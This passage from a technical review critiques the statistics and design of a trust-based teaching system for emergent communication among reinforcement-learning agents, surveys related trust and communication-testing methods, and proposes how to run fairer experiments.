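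Suppose a teacher is exactly as good as the learner and beats the learner's average half the time, independently from one episode to the next. In the long run, this teacher's score averages 0.92 and is above 0.7 in 94 per cent of episodes. The 0.7 threshold therefore lets through nearly any peer who is about as good as the learner.

Under this rule, trust builds twice as fast as it erodes, since ten good episodes raise a score from 0 to 1 and twenty bad ones bring it back to 0. Weinberg justifies the unequal steps by saying the opposite, that "trust builds slowly but erodes quickly". Swapping the steps would fit that aim. The break-even point would move from ⅓ to ⅔, a stranger would need five good episodes to pass the threshold, and a fully trusted teacher would drop out after three bad episodes instead of six.

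The generous break-even point also makes high trust less informative about how good the teachers were. Average trust rose to about 0.80 by episode 50, and by episode 100, 78 per cent of pairs had high trust. Under this rule, teachers who beat the learner's average only 41 per cent of the time would produce the same average trust and put 74 per cent of trust scores above 0.7. Weinberg also reports a transitivity of 83 per cent, meaning that when A trusts B and B trusts C, A trusts C 83 per cent of the time. This is only five percentage points above what chance would produce when 78 per cent of all possible links exist, though Weinberg takes it as a sign of genuine social structure.

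### What teaching achieved

The main comparison is between the full system and the same system without teaching. Each condition was run 30 times, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| | With teaching | Without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes until the reward reached 11.54 | 52.3 ± 6.4 | 68.7 ± 9.1 |
| Cumulative reward | 1,097.2 ± 45.3 | 1,042.5 ± 62.8 |
| Final reward | 12.825 ± 0.841 | 12.258 ± 1.424 |
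| Compositionality score | 0.383 ± 0.042 | 0.341 ± 0.038 |

The target reward of 11.54 is 90 per cent of the full system's final reward. Agents without teaching took 68.7 episodes to reach it, and agents with teaching took 16.4 fewer, which is the headline reduction of 23.9 per cent. Independent Q-learners with no communication channel ended with a reward of only 4.477.

Over 1,247 learning events, a learner's trust in its teacher had a correlation of 0.743 with the learner's later improvement. "Teaching effectiveness" was 0.687 when trust was learned and 0.423 when it was random.

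### Checking the statistics

A *t* value is the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, and values above about 2 pass the usual test. For the final reward, 30 runs per condition give

*t* = (12.825 − 12.258) / √(0.841²/30 + 1.424²/30) = 0.567 / 0.302 = 1.88

Weinberg reports a *t* value of 2.40, with a *p* value of 0.018. Recalculating *t* with 30 runs per condition gives a *p* value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 50 runs per condition, *t* is 2.42, and the *t* value reported for the comparison with independent Q-learners also fits about 50 runs. The conclusion mentions 150 runs in total, but four conditions of 30 runs make 120.

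Even the reported p-value of 0.018 is too high to meet the standard set in the methods. Weinberg planned a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons, the cut-off is 0.017.

The speed result is much better supported. The same calculation gives 16.4/2.03, or about 8.1, close to the reported 7.82 and far above any usual threshold. A common target is the right choice for comparing speed, but this one is 90 per cent of the final reward with teaching and 94 per cent of the final reward without it, so the group without teaching had to come closer to its own final reward.

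The printed confidence intervals are too wide. The formula in the methods gives an interval of 12.825 ± 1.96 × 0.841/√30, or 12.52 to 13.13, for the full system's average final reward. The table gives 11.18 to 14.39, which is about the range that would contain 95 per cent of individual runs.

A more serious oddity is that the full system and a version without goal adaptation have identical rows, with the same average, standard deviation, median and interval. Goal adaptation shifts an agent's private values after environmental changes, or towards those of a very successful peer. Weinberg takes the match as evidence that the protocols are flexible. A more likely reason is that the printed algorithm draws new values at the start of every episode, which would erase any adaptation. But then the two versions should match on every measure, and their reported decoding accuracies differ slightly (0.892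 and 0.889 before environmental changes). One of the rows may be a copying error.

An item is worth 3.5 on average to an agent picked at random, so if the four agents handed out all fourteen items without regard to preferences, their average reward would be 14 × 3.5/4 = 12.25, leaving aside the environmental changes. Giving each item to the agent who values it most would raise the average to about 18. The group without teaching ended at 12.26 and the full system at 12.83, so the agents seem to have learned to distribute the items but little about who wanted what. The independent Q-learners' average of 4.48 corresponds to about five items among the four of them, which suggests that without proposals most of the items went to nobody.

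### What the agents did not have to learn

In TSLEC, each receiver decodes a message by looking up its symbols in the sender's own vocabulary, so it understands a new symbol the first time it appears. The joint exploration problem therefore can't arise. Neither can partial pooling, since every concept gets its own symbol as soon as an agent needs one. Decoding should therefore be perfect, but accuracy was about 0.89, and Weinberg doesn't explain why. Members of the group use different symbols for the same concept, and an outsider without their vocabularies would understand nothing.

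The lessons pass on bargaining stances and contain nothing about signals. The value of a stance depends on what the other agents do. An aggressive agent may earn a lot because its three peers are accommodating. If the peers all follow its lesson, the stance may stop working for everyone.

The claim that teaching leads to more compositional protocols is even weaker. A language is compositional if the parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, as "red" and "hat" do in "red hat". TSLEC's score measures how far symbols share prefixes, but all of agent 2's symbols start with @2 by construction, whether they refer to hats or keys. The rest of each symbol is a running count in hexadecimal, so the seventeenth symbol is @210 and the eighteenth is @211. These share a longer prefix only because the agent created them one after the other. A growing vocabulary can therefore raise the score without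 any change in how symbols relate to meanings. The reported compression ratio is also inconsistent with its definition, entropy divided by 8. The reported entropy of 5.2 bits gives 0.65, not the reported 0.26.

### Whether trust found the good teachers

The trust rule itself could produce much of the 0.743 correlation between trust and improvement, so the correlation may not show that learners trusted the right peers. When a learner's rewards have been unusually low, any teacher can easily beat its recent average, so its trust in its peers rises. Its reward is also likely to recover, whatever they teach it.

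The breakdown by trust level raises a similar doubt. Learners improved by 1.82 on average after lessons from teachers with trust above 0.8, and by 0.31 after lessons from teachers with trust below 0.4. But learners never adopt strategies from teachers with trust below 0.7, so the 0.31 is probably how much they were improving anyway.

Peers' rewards also depend on how much each agent happens to value the items, not just on how well it negotiates. Suppose two agents each get three items, which one values at 6 apiece and the other at 2. They earn 18 and 6, so the first looks like a far better negotiator although both got the same share. If agents draw new values every episode, as in the printed algorithm, the trust scores partly reflect the luck of each draw.

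After these checks, the evidence shows only that teaching sped up learning in one small bargaining task, not that trust caused the gain. Weinberg reports neither the speed nor the final reward of agents with random trust, so learners might have done as well by listening to everyone.

### What should count as evidence

A learner could judge teachers by the reward it gets after taking their advice. In *Peer Learning*, each agent practises in its own copy of the same task and asks all its peers what they would do in its situation. It then picks one suggestion, possibly its own, with a probability proportional to e^(trust/temperature). If it is choosing between two peers with trust scores of 1 and 0, it follows the more trusted one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time at 0.2. The temperature starts high and falls, so the agent samples widely at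 first and later mostly follows the peers it trusts most. After following a suggestion, it moves its trust in that peer towards the reward it received plus its estimate of future reward.

Derstroff and colleagues found that groups could isolate peers who gave deliberately bad advice, and that honest but weak performers could still help others learn. In a simpler version, the learner judges each suggestion by its own estimates and keeps no record of who made it. With this method, a novice may reject an expert's advice at the start of training.

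This kind of evidence suits signalling because it reflects how the advice works with the learner's own partner. Suppose a successful teacher uses the opposite code from the learner. TSLEC's rule would raise the learner's trust in that teacher whenever the learner's own average reward was below 1. But a learner that tried the advice with its existing partner would earn 0 and stop trusting the teacher. Derstroff and colleagues offer another version in which peers pool their experiences into one leaderboard of advisers. This helps agents find experts faster when they all have the same task, but it would mislead agents whose partners use different codes.

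*Trust-MARL* (2025), a system for vehicles merging onto a motorway, also bases trust on the agent's own interests. The agent's trust in another vehicle rises when that vehicle's behaviour helps the agent reach its goal. The agent drives defensively when trust is below a threshold and yields or opens a gap when trust is above it.

A designer who knows the correct answer can use it to train agents' trust in one another. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) placed agents on a square grid and had them try to agree on the value 1. Some started with 0 by mistake, and faulty agents always sent 0. In each round, a reliable agent picked its value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusted. It trusted every neighbour at first, and each round it could use Q-learning to switch its trust in one neighbour on or off.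 Its reward was 1 if it and all its neighbours held the correct value, and −1 otherwise.

After 20,000 training episodes, these agents reached the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone, and the approach performed about as well on grids of up to 100 agents. But their trust was not very accurate. They ignored many reliable neighbours and often kept their own values. The reward may be partly why. If its description is taken literally, an agent next to a permanently faulty neighbour can never earn 1, because that neighbour always holds 0, so the reward doesn't help the agent learn whom to ignore. The method also needs someone who knows the correct value during training, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible afterwards.

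Emergent Trust Learning, from Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, drops the teachers altogether. Agents send no messages and don't need to know who anyone is. Each one keeps a trust value between −1 and 1, which changes at each step by

α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-run trust − current trust)

Support measures how well things are going for the agent, and dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. In the main test, a platform carrying four units of food descends through a four-floor tower with one agent on each floor. Each agent can eat up to two units, and everyone survives if each eats one. The agents change floors at random after each round. The agents kept a success rate above 90 per cent, while ordinary Q-learners never settled into stable cooperation.

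Chen (2025), the thesis behind the method in *In Trust We Survive*, shows that the designer supplied part of this cooperation. An agent with trust above 0.5 that isn't very hungry follows a fixed instruction to eat one unit, and the thesis counts eating less than two units as success. The thesis defines support as the share of food left when the platform arrives. If everyone eats one unit, the top agent sees a full platform and the bottom agent sees a quarter of one. With α at 0.1, the top agent gains 0.1 in trust and the bottom agent gains only 0.025, even though everyone above it has behaved fairly. Trust in this system therefore depends partly on an agent's position, much as trust in TSLEC depends partly on what a peer values.

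A teacher's confidence is cheap to observe but riskier to rely on. Bontemps and Banerjee (2026), in *Learning Whom to Trust*, simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two options, learned from the rewards, and gave more weight to peers who had chosen quickly and on strong evidence. A little social influence left groups slow and undecided. Moderate influence helped them correct mistakes sooner, but strong influence could lock them into agreement on the worse option, even when everyone had started out neutral. They derive the point at which a small shared leaning starts to grow:

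critical weight on peers = σ² / (β × *a* × *C*₀)

Here σ is the noise in a decision, β is the agent's sensitivity to differences in value, *a* is the amount of evidence it needs before choosing, and *C*₀ is its confidence when it has no preference. The more confident undecided agents appear, the less influence a group can safely allow. Bontemps and Banerjee also found that making influence depend on confidence increased the number of wrong agreements at the setting they tested.

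Trusting agents more when they agree with the majority carries a similar risk. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) updates trust among language-model agents from past performance, a separate checker's score and agreement with the majority. The agreement measure would lower trust in an agent that is the only one to be right. In a signalling group, it could also protect a shared code that uses the same signal for two states.

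### How fast trust should change

*Trust-MARL* uses a moving average, which is easier to interpret than TSLEC's fixed steps. The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the latest outcome, which counts as 1 if the teacher helped and 0 if it didn't. A teacher that helps half the time scores around 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 selects teachers that help at least about 70 per cent of the time. With TSLEC's steps, a teacher that helps half the time has an average score of 0.92.

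Giving recent outcomes more weight makes trust adapt faster but also makes it noisier. Derstroff and colleagues gave the latest outcome a weight of 0.99, so earlier outcomes barely affect the score. This can work when the outcome includes a good estimate of future reward, but in a simple signalling game with rewards of 0 and 1, one unlucky round would lower a perfect teacher's score from 1 to 0.01.

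Chen found that a faster rate worked better in the tower. Success stabilised above 90 per cent with α at 0.1, at about 80 per cent with 0.05 and at about 75 per cent with 0.01. A stronger reaction to hunger also helped. Even so, when the experimenters forced all agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the group took about 3,000 episodes to get back to 90 per cent. After 2,000 greedy episodes it needed about 4,000, so early greed delayed cooperation but didn't prevent it.

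Agents can also distrust their peers too early. In *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022) examined a rule under which an agent temporarily blocks any peer whose recommendation performs badly for it. Early on, honest agents know little and recommend poor options in good faith, so they block each other. When every agent can talk to every other, the damage is limited. But if the honest agents form a line and share one malicious neighbour, news of the best option may take time doubly exponential in the number of agents to reach the far end. In simulated networks with half of all possible links, agents using this rule could do worse than agents that blocked no one, and with a quarter of the links they could do worse than agents learning alone.

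Their remedy is to block a peer only if its advice fails and the learner's own favourite option hasn't changed recently, because a learner whose favourite is still changing can't yet judge advice well. Under this rule, an agent's long-run losses grow with *K*/*n* plus the number of malicious peers directly connected to it, where *K* is the number of options and *n* the number of honest agents. For 100 options, 20 honest agents and two malicious neighbours, that is 5 + 2 = 7, compared with 100 for an agent learning alone (ignoring constants). Malicious agents elsewhere in the network make no difference in the long run.

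The condition carries over fairly naturally to signalling. A learner could keep its trust scores fixed until its own protocol has stopped changing, and only then start to drop teachers. An agent that stops listening sooner also deprives others of what it would have heard and passed on. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) makes this point about agents who grow self-reliant too early in a fixed network.

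### When a trusted teacher turns bad

A teacher can deteriorate because it has learned something harmful, because its environment has changed or because someone has taken control of it. The harm it does depends on how long learners go on following it, and the rules differ a great deal in this respect:

| Rule | Starting point | Bad outcomes in a row before the learner stops following |
|---|---|---|
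| TSLEC, steps of +0.1 and −0.05 | Trust of 1, threshold 0.7 | 6 |
| The same steps swapped | Trust of 1, threshold 0.7 | 3 |
| Moving average, latest outcome weighted 0.1 | Trust of 1, threshold 0.7 | 4 |
| Running total of evidence minus ½ | 100 good signals of 0.9, threshold 0 | 100 signals of 0.1 |

The running total comes from *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), where each transmission between robots comes with an estimate between 0 and 1 of whether the sender is trustworthy. The method subtracts ½ from each estimate and adds up the results, so estimates above ½ raise the total and those below ½ lower it. Errors in the estimates average out, which suits robots that are either honest or malicious from the start. But the total has no upper limit, so a robot that someone hijacks after a long period of good behaviour can stay trusted long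 after it starts to misbehave.

TSLEC's figure of six is optimistic, because learners update their trust only in peers that taught in that episode, and a peer teaches only when it beats its own ten-episode average. Suppose a fully trusted teacher's typical reward drops from 15 to 8. At first it rarely beats its old average, so it stops teaching and its trust score stays at 1, while learners keep using the stance it taught them. After about ten episodes its average has fallen to 8, and it starts teaching again in roughly half of all episodes, losing 0.05 of trust each time if the learner's average is higher. Its score reaches the threshold after about twelve more episodes, so the whole delay takes up more than a fifth of the run. Updating trust in every peer after every episode, whether or not it taught, would remove most of that delay.

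Fung and colleagues' agents can cut off a neighbour in a single step, but they can't detect that a neighbour has changed, because they choose whom to trust based only on their current trust settings, not on the messages they receive. They learn which neighbours to ignore over thousands of episodes in which the faulty agents stay in the same places. If a different neighbour became faulty after training, they would not change whom they trust.

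Chen tested a trust-based agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. In each round, the players score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner 0. One opponent cooperated for the first fifth of the game and then defected until the end. Against it, the trust-based agent averaged 1.47 points per round, compared with 1.39 for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Chen attributes the better score to the gradual decline of trust.

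The published figures suggest instead that the trust-based agent gained its advantage by exploiting the opponent early on, and that its slow loss of trust cost it points. If *c* is the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates and *m* is the share in which both players do, these payoffs give the agent a score of 1.8 − *c* − *m* against this opponent. The trust-based agent cooperated in 23.4 per cent of rounds and scored 1.47, so both players cooperated in only about 9.6 per cent. The opponent's score of 1.64 implies almost the same figure. The opponent cooperated in 20 per cent of rounds, so the trust-based agent must have defected in about half of those rounds, earning 5 points each time. After the opponent started defecting, the agent still cooperated in about 17 per cent of the remaining rounds, compared with about 1 per cent for tit-for-tat. Chen names slow adaptation to persistent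 defectors as a weakness and suggests letting trust fall faster after repeated betrayal.

Gradual trust did help against an opponent that began badly and then became cooperative. The agent scored 2.75 against it, and tit-for-tat scored 2.61. A designer who makes trust fall quickly should therefore let peers regain it. The blocking rules of Vial and colleagues suspend a peer only temporarily, and the choice rule in *Peer Learning* never gives any peer a probability of exactly zero, although a very low temperature comes close. A designer can also let distrusted peers speak but require their claims to be verified. In the language-model system, agents must treat messages from low-trust peers as counterexamples to check, not as direct evidence.

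## Testing whether a protocol is shared and whether trust improved it

Agents that ignore their messages can pass a test of shared meaning, because replacing a partner's messages with a stranger's doesn't change how they act. A builder therefore has to show that the agents use the channel, then test whether they agree on what the signals mean, and only then ask whether trust improved the protocol.

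### Messages that nobody acts on

Positive signalling is easy to look for in a log by listing each message next to what the sender saw or did and checking for a pattern. But *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) found that such a pattern can appear even when the messages have no effect on any agent.

Two agents with partly conflicting interests played games in which each had two, four or eight possible acts. In every round they saw a new table of random rewards for each combination of acts, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. Lowe and colleagues measured how much information an agent's message carried about its own next act, with 0 meaning none. They also trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before the other agent saw them:

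| Training | Two acts | Four acts | Eight acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced at random | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and acts | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages were about as informative when nobody could receive them. In the two-act games, the agents' average reward was also practically the same with normal messages (1.43) as with random replacements (1.42).

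The pattern came from the network's design. To choose good acts, its last hidden layer had to separate situations that called for different acts. The message output used the same layer, so messages also tended to differ between those situations, even without any training. The receivers had little to gain from the messages, because they could predict the other agent's act about as well from the reward table alone. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common, but they suspect it can happen whenever messages and acts share layers.

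### Changing the message

A better test is to keep the receiver's situation fixed, change the message and see whether its choice of act changes. The causal influence of communication measures this effect. It is the quantity that Jaques and colleagues used as a reward, averaged over messages:

influence = Σ P(message) × P(act, given message) × ln [P(act, given message) / P(act)]

The sum runs over all messages and acts, and P(act) is the probability of the act averaged over the messages. The tester then averages the result over many situations.

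Suppose a receiver can see whether a gate is open or shut, and the two signals are equally common. When the gate is open, the receiver performs act A 80 per cent of the time after signal 1 and 20 per cent after signal 2. When the gate is shut, the percentages are reversed. In either situation, the influence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. But if the tester combined the data for both situations, act A would follow each signal half the time and the receiver would appear to ignore them. Lowe and colleagues point out this flaw in an earlier measure, which compared messages and acts without accounting for the situation.

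Their own algorithm needs a small change to work on a signalling game. It weights each message by how likely the sender was to send it in that situation. A perfect sender always uses the same message for a given state, so that message gets all the weight and the measured influence is 0, even if the receiver follows every message. Giving all messages equal weight solves this.

The published scores also have a different zero point from the formula. With four messages, a receiver that ignores them gets the minimum score of 1.386 (ln 4). The average in the two-act games was 1.408, so the influence was apparently only about 0.02. The score was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of the two-act games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-act games.

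A simpler test, switching off the channel after training, can mislead. A neural network that has never received an empty message may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is safer to train a second group without a channel from the start and compare the rewards. A tester who can't train a second group could give the receiver a real message from another round, which is a familiar kind of input. The reward comparison is still necessary, because messages can influence the receiver without leading to better acts.

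### Pairs that succeed by misunderstanding

Agents that communicate successfully may still not mean the same thing by a signal. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that took turns as sender and receiver. Such an agent can send in one code and interpret its partner's signals in another, and still succeed every time if its partner uses the two codes the other way round.

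The sender and receiver were in separate environments. The sender saw one of two states, such as a red or green light, but not what the receiver did. The receiver saw only the signal and chose whether to open or close a switch. Both got a reward of 1 for the right act and −1 for the wrong one, but nobody told them which act was right for each state. Each agent kept a running total of the reward from each signal, with separate totals for each state when sending and each act when receiving. It invented new signals when it needed them and forgot those it had not used in its last 20 episodes.

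Each experiment had two phases of 10,000 episodes. The agents first developed a protocol, and then the experimenters gave them new partners and let them continue learning. Kondylidis and colleagues repeated every experiment 1,000 times. To measure shared meaning, they checked whether the sender would have chosen the same act as the receiver if it had received its own signal:

| Agents in the first phase | Reward | Same act | Change in the second phase | Final reward | Same act |
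|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 50% | All three interact | 0.71 | 69% |

Since a wrong act costs 1, a reward of 0.80 means that the agents chose correctly 90 per cent of the time.

The pairs always learned to coordinate, but they shared meanings in only about half of the runs. Kondylidis and colleagues report that the sender's intention was almost always met in 40 per cent of runs and almost never met in another 40 per cent. The standard deviation of 0.49 suggests that both shares were closer to half. Pairs that shared meanings adapted to the third agent, but groups that began with opposite meanings generally did not recover full success.

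This happens because agent 1 sends in one code and agent 2 in the opposite code, and each has learned to interpret the other. The newcomer receives both codes but has only one response to each signal, so it can understand only one of its partners. Likewise, only one partner can understand what it sends. If the original pair doesn't change, at most four of the six combinations of sender and receiver can work with the same two signals. Extra signals would help, and these groups did end up with 2.75 signals on average instead of 2.

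When three agents interact from the start, each receiver has to understand two senders, so those senders must use the signals in the same way. This applies to every receiver, which pushes the whole group towards one code. Having more agents is not enough by itself, since groups of four did no better when the experimenters split them into two camps and allowed communication only between camps. About half of these groups coordinated through misunderstandings, and their average reward was only 0.68 after 10,000 episodes in which all agents could interact freely.

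Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared meanings necessarily require at least three agents, all of whom interact with each other. But about half the pairs reached shared meanings by luck, so these conditions made shared meanings reliable rather than possible. The result also held with three states and with unequal rewards. A designer who needs only two agents could train them with a third and then remove it.

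Hulagadri (2024), in *Convergence to a Common Protocol in Emergent Communication*, found a similar pattern in neural networks that described lists of five numbers to each other. Three agents that all interacted with one another developed a common protocol. A pair did not, and neither did three agents in a ring, where each spoke to one neighbour and listened to the other. Each experiment used only three random seeds. The pair and the ring did develop common protocols when each agent first had to interpret its own message before sending it to another. Playing an agent's messages back to it is also an easy test of shared meaning, as long as the agent can both send and receive.

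### Pairing agents with strangers

All the members of one group may share a code that is the opposite of another group's. Kondylidis and colleagues gave newcomers thousands of episodes to adapt, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen at a first meeting. A stricter new-partner test pairs agents from separate training runs and allows no further learning. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual measure:

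gap = average score with training partners − average score with partners from other runs

A small gap means the agents do about as well with strangers as with familiar partners, although both scores could still be low. The tester should have each agent send to the other, because a stranger may understand a sender who can't understand the stranger.

Such a test can seem to provide more evidence than it does. Suppose three separately trained pairs have each learned one of the two perfect codes in the two-state game. At least two must have the same code, so at least one of the three ways to match the pairs will succeed. The three results are therefore not independent. To account for this, Wolski and colleagues use each training run in only one pairing when they estimate the uncertainty of the average.

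They also warn that scores with strangers tend to cluster around a few values, so a small sample can miss some of them. In the two-state game, each pairing scores either 0 or 1. Even when each group chooses its code arbitrarily, four independent pairings have a 1 in 16 chance of all scoring 1. With ten pairings, the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

In most such tests, the strangers are agents trained by the same program with different random seeds, but in practice different people may have written the programs that train them. To see how much this matters, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of a method for training agents to cooperate with strangers, varying the type of network and other technical details. They trained each version eight times on Yokai, a cooperative game. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from their own version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions. Different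 seeds were therefore a fair substitute for different implementations, at least for this method and game. The comparison left out 11 versions whose agents did badly with their own partners. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the gap, but someone choosing a method would also want to know how often it failed.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes harder tests, in which the partners are agents trained by other methods, a program that imitates human players, or real people. There is no particular reason to expect arbitrary signals to work with any of these partners. The right test depends on which partners the system will meet. A closed fleet of robots, for example, may only need to work with replacements trained within the fleet.

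Before running these tests on TSLEC, the tester would have to take away the receivers' access to the sender's vocabulary and make them learn the symbols.

### Whether receivers understand the parts

A shared code may still fail when agents need to describe something new. Researchers often look for compositional structure with a score called topographic similarity, which measures how strongly the differences between objects correlate with the differences between their messages, across all pairs of objects. A high score means senders describe similar objects with similar messages. It doesn't show that receivers understand the parts of a message or that the agents share a protocol. In Hulagadri's experiment, the agents in the ring had not developed a common protocol, but they scored about as high as the fully connected group.

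A low score can also be misleading if the measure assumes a fixed word order. Hulagadri gives the example of "domi est" and "est domi", which both mean "he is at home" in Latin. A common measure, which counts the letter changes needed to turn one phrase into the other, treats them as completely different.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) examines a test of the receiver's understanding. The four equally likely states are a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and the other signals the colour. An ordinary urn learner has a separate urn for each of the four pairs of signals. It can learn to respond perfectly, but only by treating each pair as a single unit.

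To expose this, the tester replaces the signal for "red" with a new one, "rouge". A receiver who understands the parts should still know that "rouge dress" refers to a dress, so it would choose between two acts and succeed half the time. The ordinary urn learner has never encountered "rouge dress", so it chooses among all four acts and succeeds a quarter of the time. Since half the messages contain "rouge", overall success falls to 75 per cent for the first receiver and 62.5 per cent for the second. Freeborn measures the same difference as information: the first receiver loses half a bit per message on average, and the second loses a full bit.

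Freeborn proposes two receivers that can pass this test. The simpler one has an urn for each of the four individual signals. After a success with "red dress", it adds a ball for the successful act to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. If it chose acts in proportion to the combined contents of the two urns, it would be right only half the time, because both urns also contain balls for other acts, so it needs a rule that strongly favours the act with the most balls across both urns. The other receiver learns about whole messages as well as their parts. It passes only if it assumes that an unknown signal doesn't change the meaning of a familiar one in the same message. Otherwise it loses a full bit of information, as the ordinary learner does.

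A receiver can pass the replacement test and still fail on new combinations. If the simpler receiver never encountered a blue suit in training, its "blue" urn would favour the act for a blue dress and its "suit" urn would favour the act for a red suit, both of which are wrong. A receiver would need to choose the garment and the colour separately to combine them in a new way. Checking a protocol therefore takes both tests, one that replaces a familiar signal and one that uses combinations left out of training.

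### Losing part of the message

A protocol that works on a clean channel may depend on every symbol arriving. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained senders to describe photographs in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The receiver used the message to pick the right photograph from 1,024 candidates in training and up to 4,096 in the test. In some versions, the channel randomly replaced symbols with a marker for "unknown", and the sender received no information about which ones.

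With 4,096 candidates and a clean channel, agents trained with and without noise both succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When each symbol had a 50 per cent chance of being masked, agents trained at that noise level succeeded 68 per cent of the time, and those trained without noise 6 per cent. These are averages over ten random seeds. Testing only on a clean channel would therefore have missed almost all of the difference between the two protocols.

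Vital and colleagues attribute the improvement to the senders learning to spread information redundantly across the message, so that part of it would be enough. That is probably part of the reason, but receivers trained on a clean channel had also never encountered the "unknown" marker. Some of their failures may therefore have come from the unfamiliar input, as can also happen when a tester switches off a channel. To separate the two effects, the tester could keep the original sender fixed and train a new receiver on its masked messages. If that receiver did well, the messages must already have contained enough redundancy.

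Training with noise made agents less accurate on a clean channel when the training task was easy. After training with only 16 candidates, agents choosing from 4,096 on a clean channel were correct 27 per cent of the time if they had trained with noise and 39 per cent if they had not. Training with noise also gave no extra protection against noise in the images themselves. A builder should therefore test the kinds of noise the system is likely to face. The tests should also vary which symbols are missing, because in agents trained without noise, losing the first symbol sometimes reduced success by about ten percentage points more than losing another.

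### Separating trust from teaching

If the protocol passes these tests, the builder can ask whether trust deserves any of the credit. Weinberg's comparison of teaching with no teaching can't answer this. A better experiment would train several versions of the same group:

| Version | Whom learners follow | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | Nobody; they practise instead | The result of practice alone |
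| Equal-weight teaching | All teachers equally | The effect of teaching |
| Shuffled trust | Teachers with randomly reassigned trust scores | The effect of following some teachers more than others |
| Learned trust | Teachers they have come to trust | The effect of choosing the right teachers |
| Known-best teacher | The teacher that helps them most | The most that choosing could achieve |

Another version should have no teachers but use the best repairs for individual learners, such as spare signals and the signalling and listening losses. If it does best, the experimenters should add the same repairs to the other versions and repeat the comparison, since a builder could use teachers and repairs together.

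For shuffled trust, the experimenters can record the scores from a run with learned trust and assign them to different teachers in a new run. They should keep the same assignment throughout the run, because reshuffling the scores in every episode would give each teacher about the same weight in the long run. The group should also be larger than the one in TSLEC, because with only three peers, one random shuffle in six leaves every score with its original teacher.

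To find the best teacher for a learner, experimenters can make several copies of the learner, give each a different teacher and see which copy does best with the learner's usual partners. The teacher with the highest reward may not be the best choice, because it may use the opposite code from those partners. Real learners couldn't run this test, but it gives a useful upper limit on how much choosing a teacher well can help.

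Every version needs the same communication budget. Otherwise the taught group may do better just because its members received more information. One way to equalize the budget is to count each round of practice and each lesson as an exchange, and to limit message length in both. If every group gets 10,000 exchanges, a group that uses 2,000 for lessons has 8,000 left for practice, while a group without teaching can practise 10,000 times.

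Some of the teachers should be bad, because learners gain nothing from choosing whom to trust if all teachers are equally helpful. The bad teachers could include some who confuse two states, some who give wrong advice on purpose, and some who are successful but use an incompatible code. The experimenters should vary the proportion of bad teachers, for example from none to a quarter and then half of the group.

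The outcomes should include the time taken to reach a common target score, success in the rarest state and success with strangers. Kim explains why an equal training budget isn't always fair when comparing success with strangers. Members of larger groups practise less with each partner if every agent gets the same amount of training, but train much more in total if every pair does. An experiment on trust could report success with strangers twice, once when the groups reach the same success rate with their own partners, as Kim did, and again at the end of the common budget.

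### How many runs are enough

Weinberg reports that teaching raised the final reward by 0.485 standard deviations. To plan a new experiment, suppose that the true effect is this large and that the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. The number of runs they need in each condition is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.485² ≈ 67

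The 1.96 comes from the significance cut-off and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With the 30 runs per condition that Weinberg describes, the chance of detecting such an effect would be only about 47 per cent.

Even 67 runs per condition may be too few to test trust, because the effect size of 0.485 comes from comparing teaching with no teaching, and the difference between learned trust and equal-weight teaching could easily be smaller. If it is half as large, the experiment needs four times as many runs, or about 267 per condition. Testing learned trust against three alternatives with a Bonferroni correction would also raise the original 67 to about 90. Differences in speed may be much easier to detect. The one in TSLEC was about two standard deviations, and fewer than ten runs per condition would be enough to detect an effect of that size.

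Each training run counts as one observation, however many agents or lessons it contains. Agents in the same run learn from each other, so their results aren't independent. Weinberg's 1,247 learning events therefore provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs would.

### Which results would favour trust

The experimenters should first compare agents that learn from the known-best teacher with agents that weight all teachers equally. If both groups perform equally well, the choice of teacher makes no difference in this task, and the experiment can't show whether trust helps agents choose good teachers. If the agents with the known-best teacher do better, choosing teachers by trust could improve on equal weighting.

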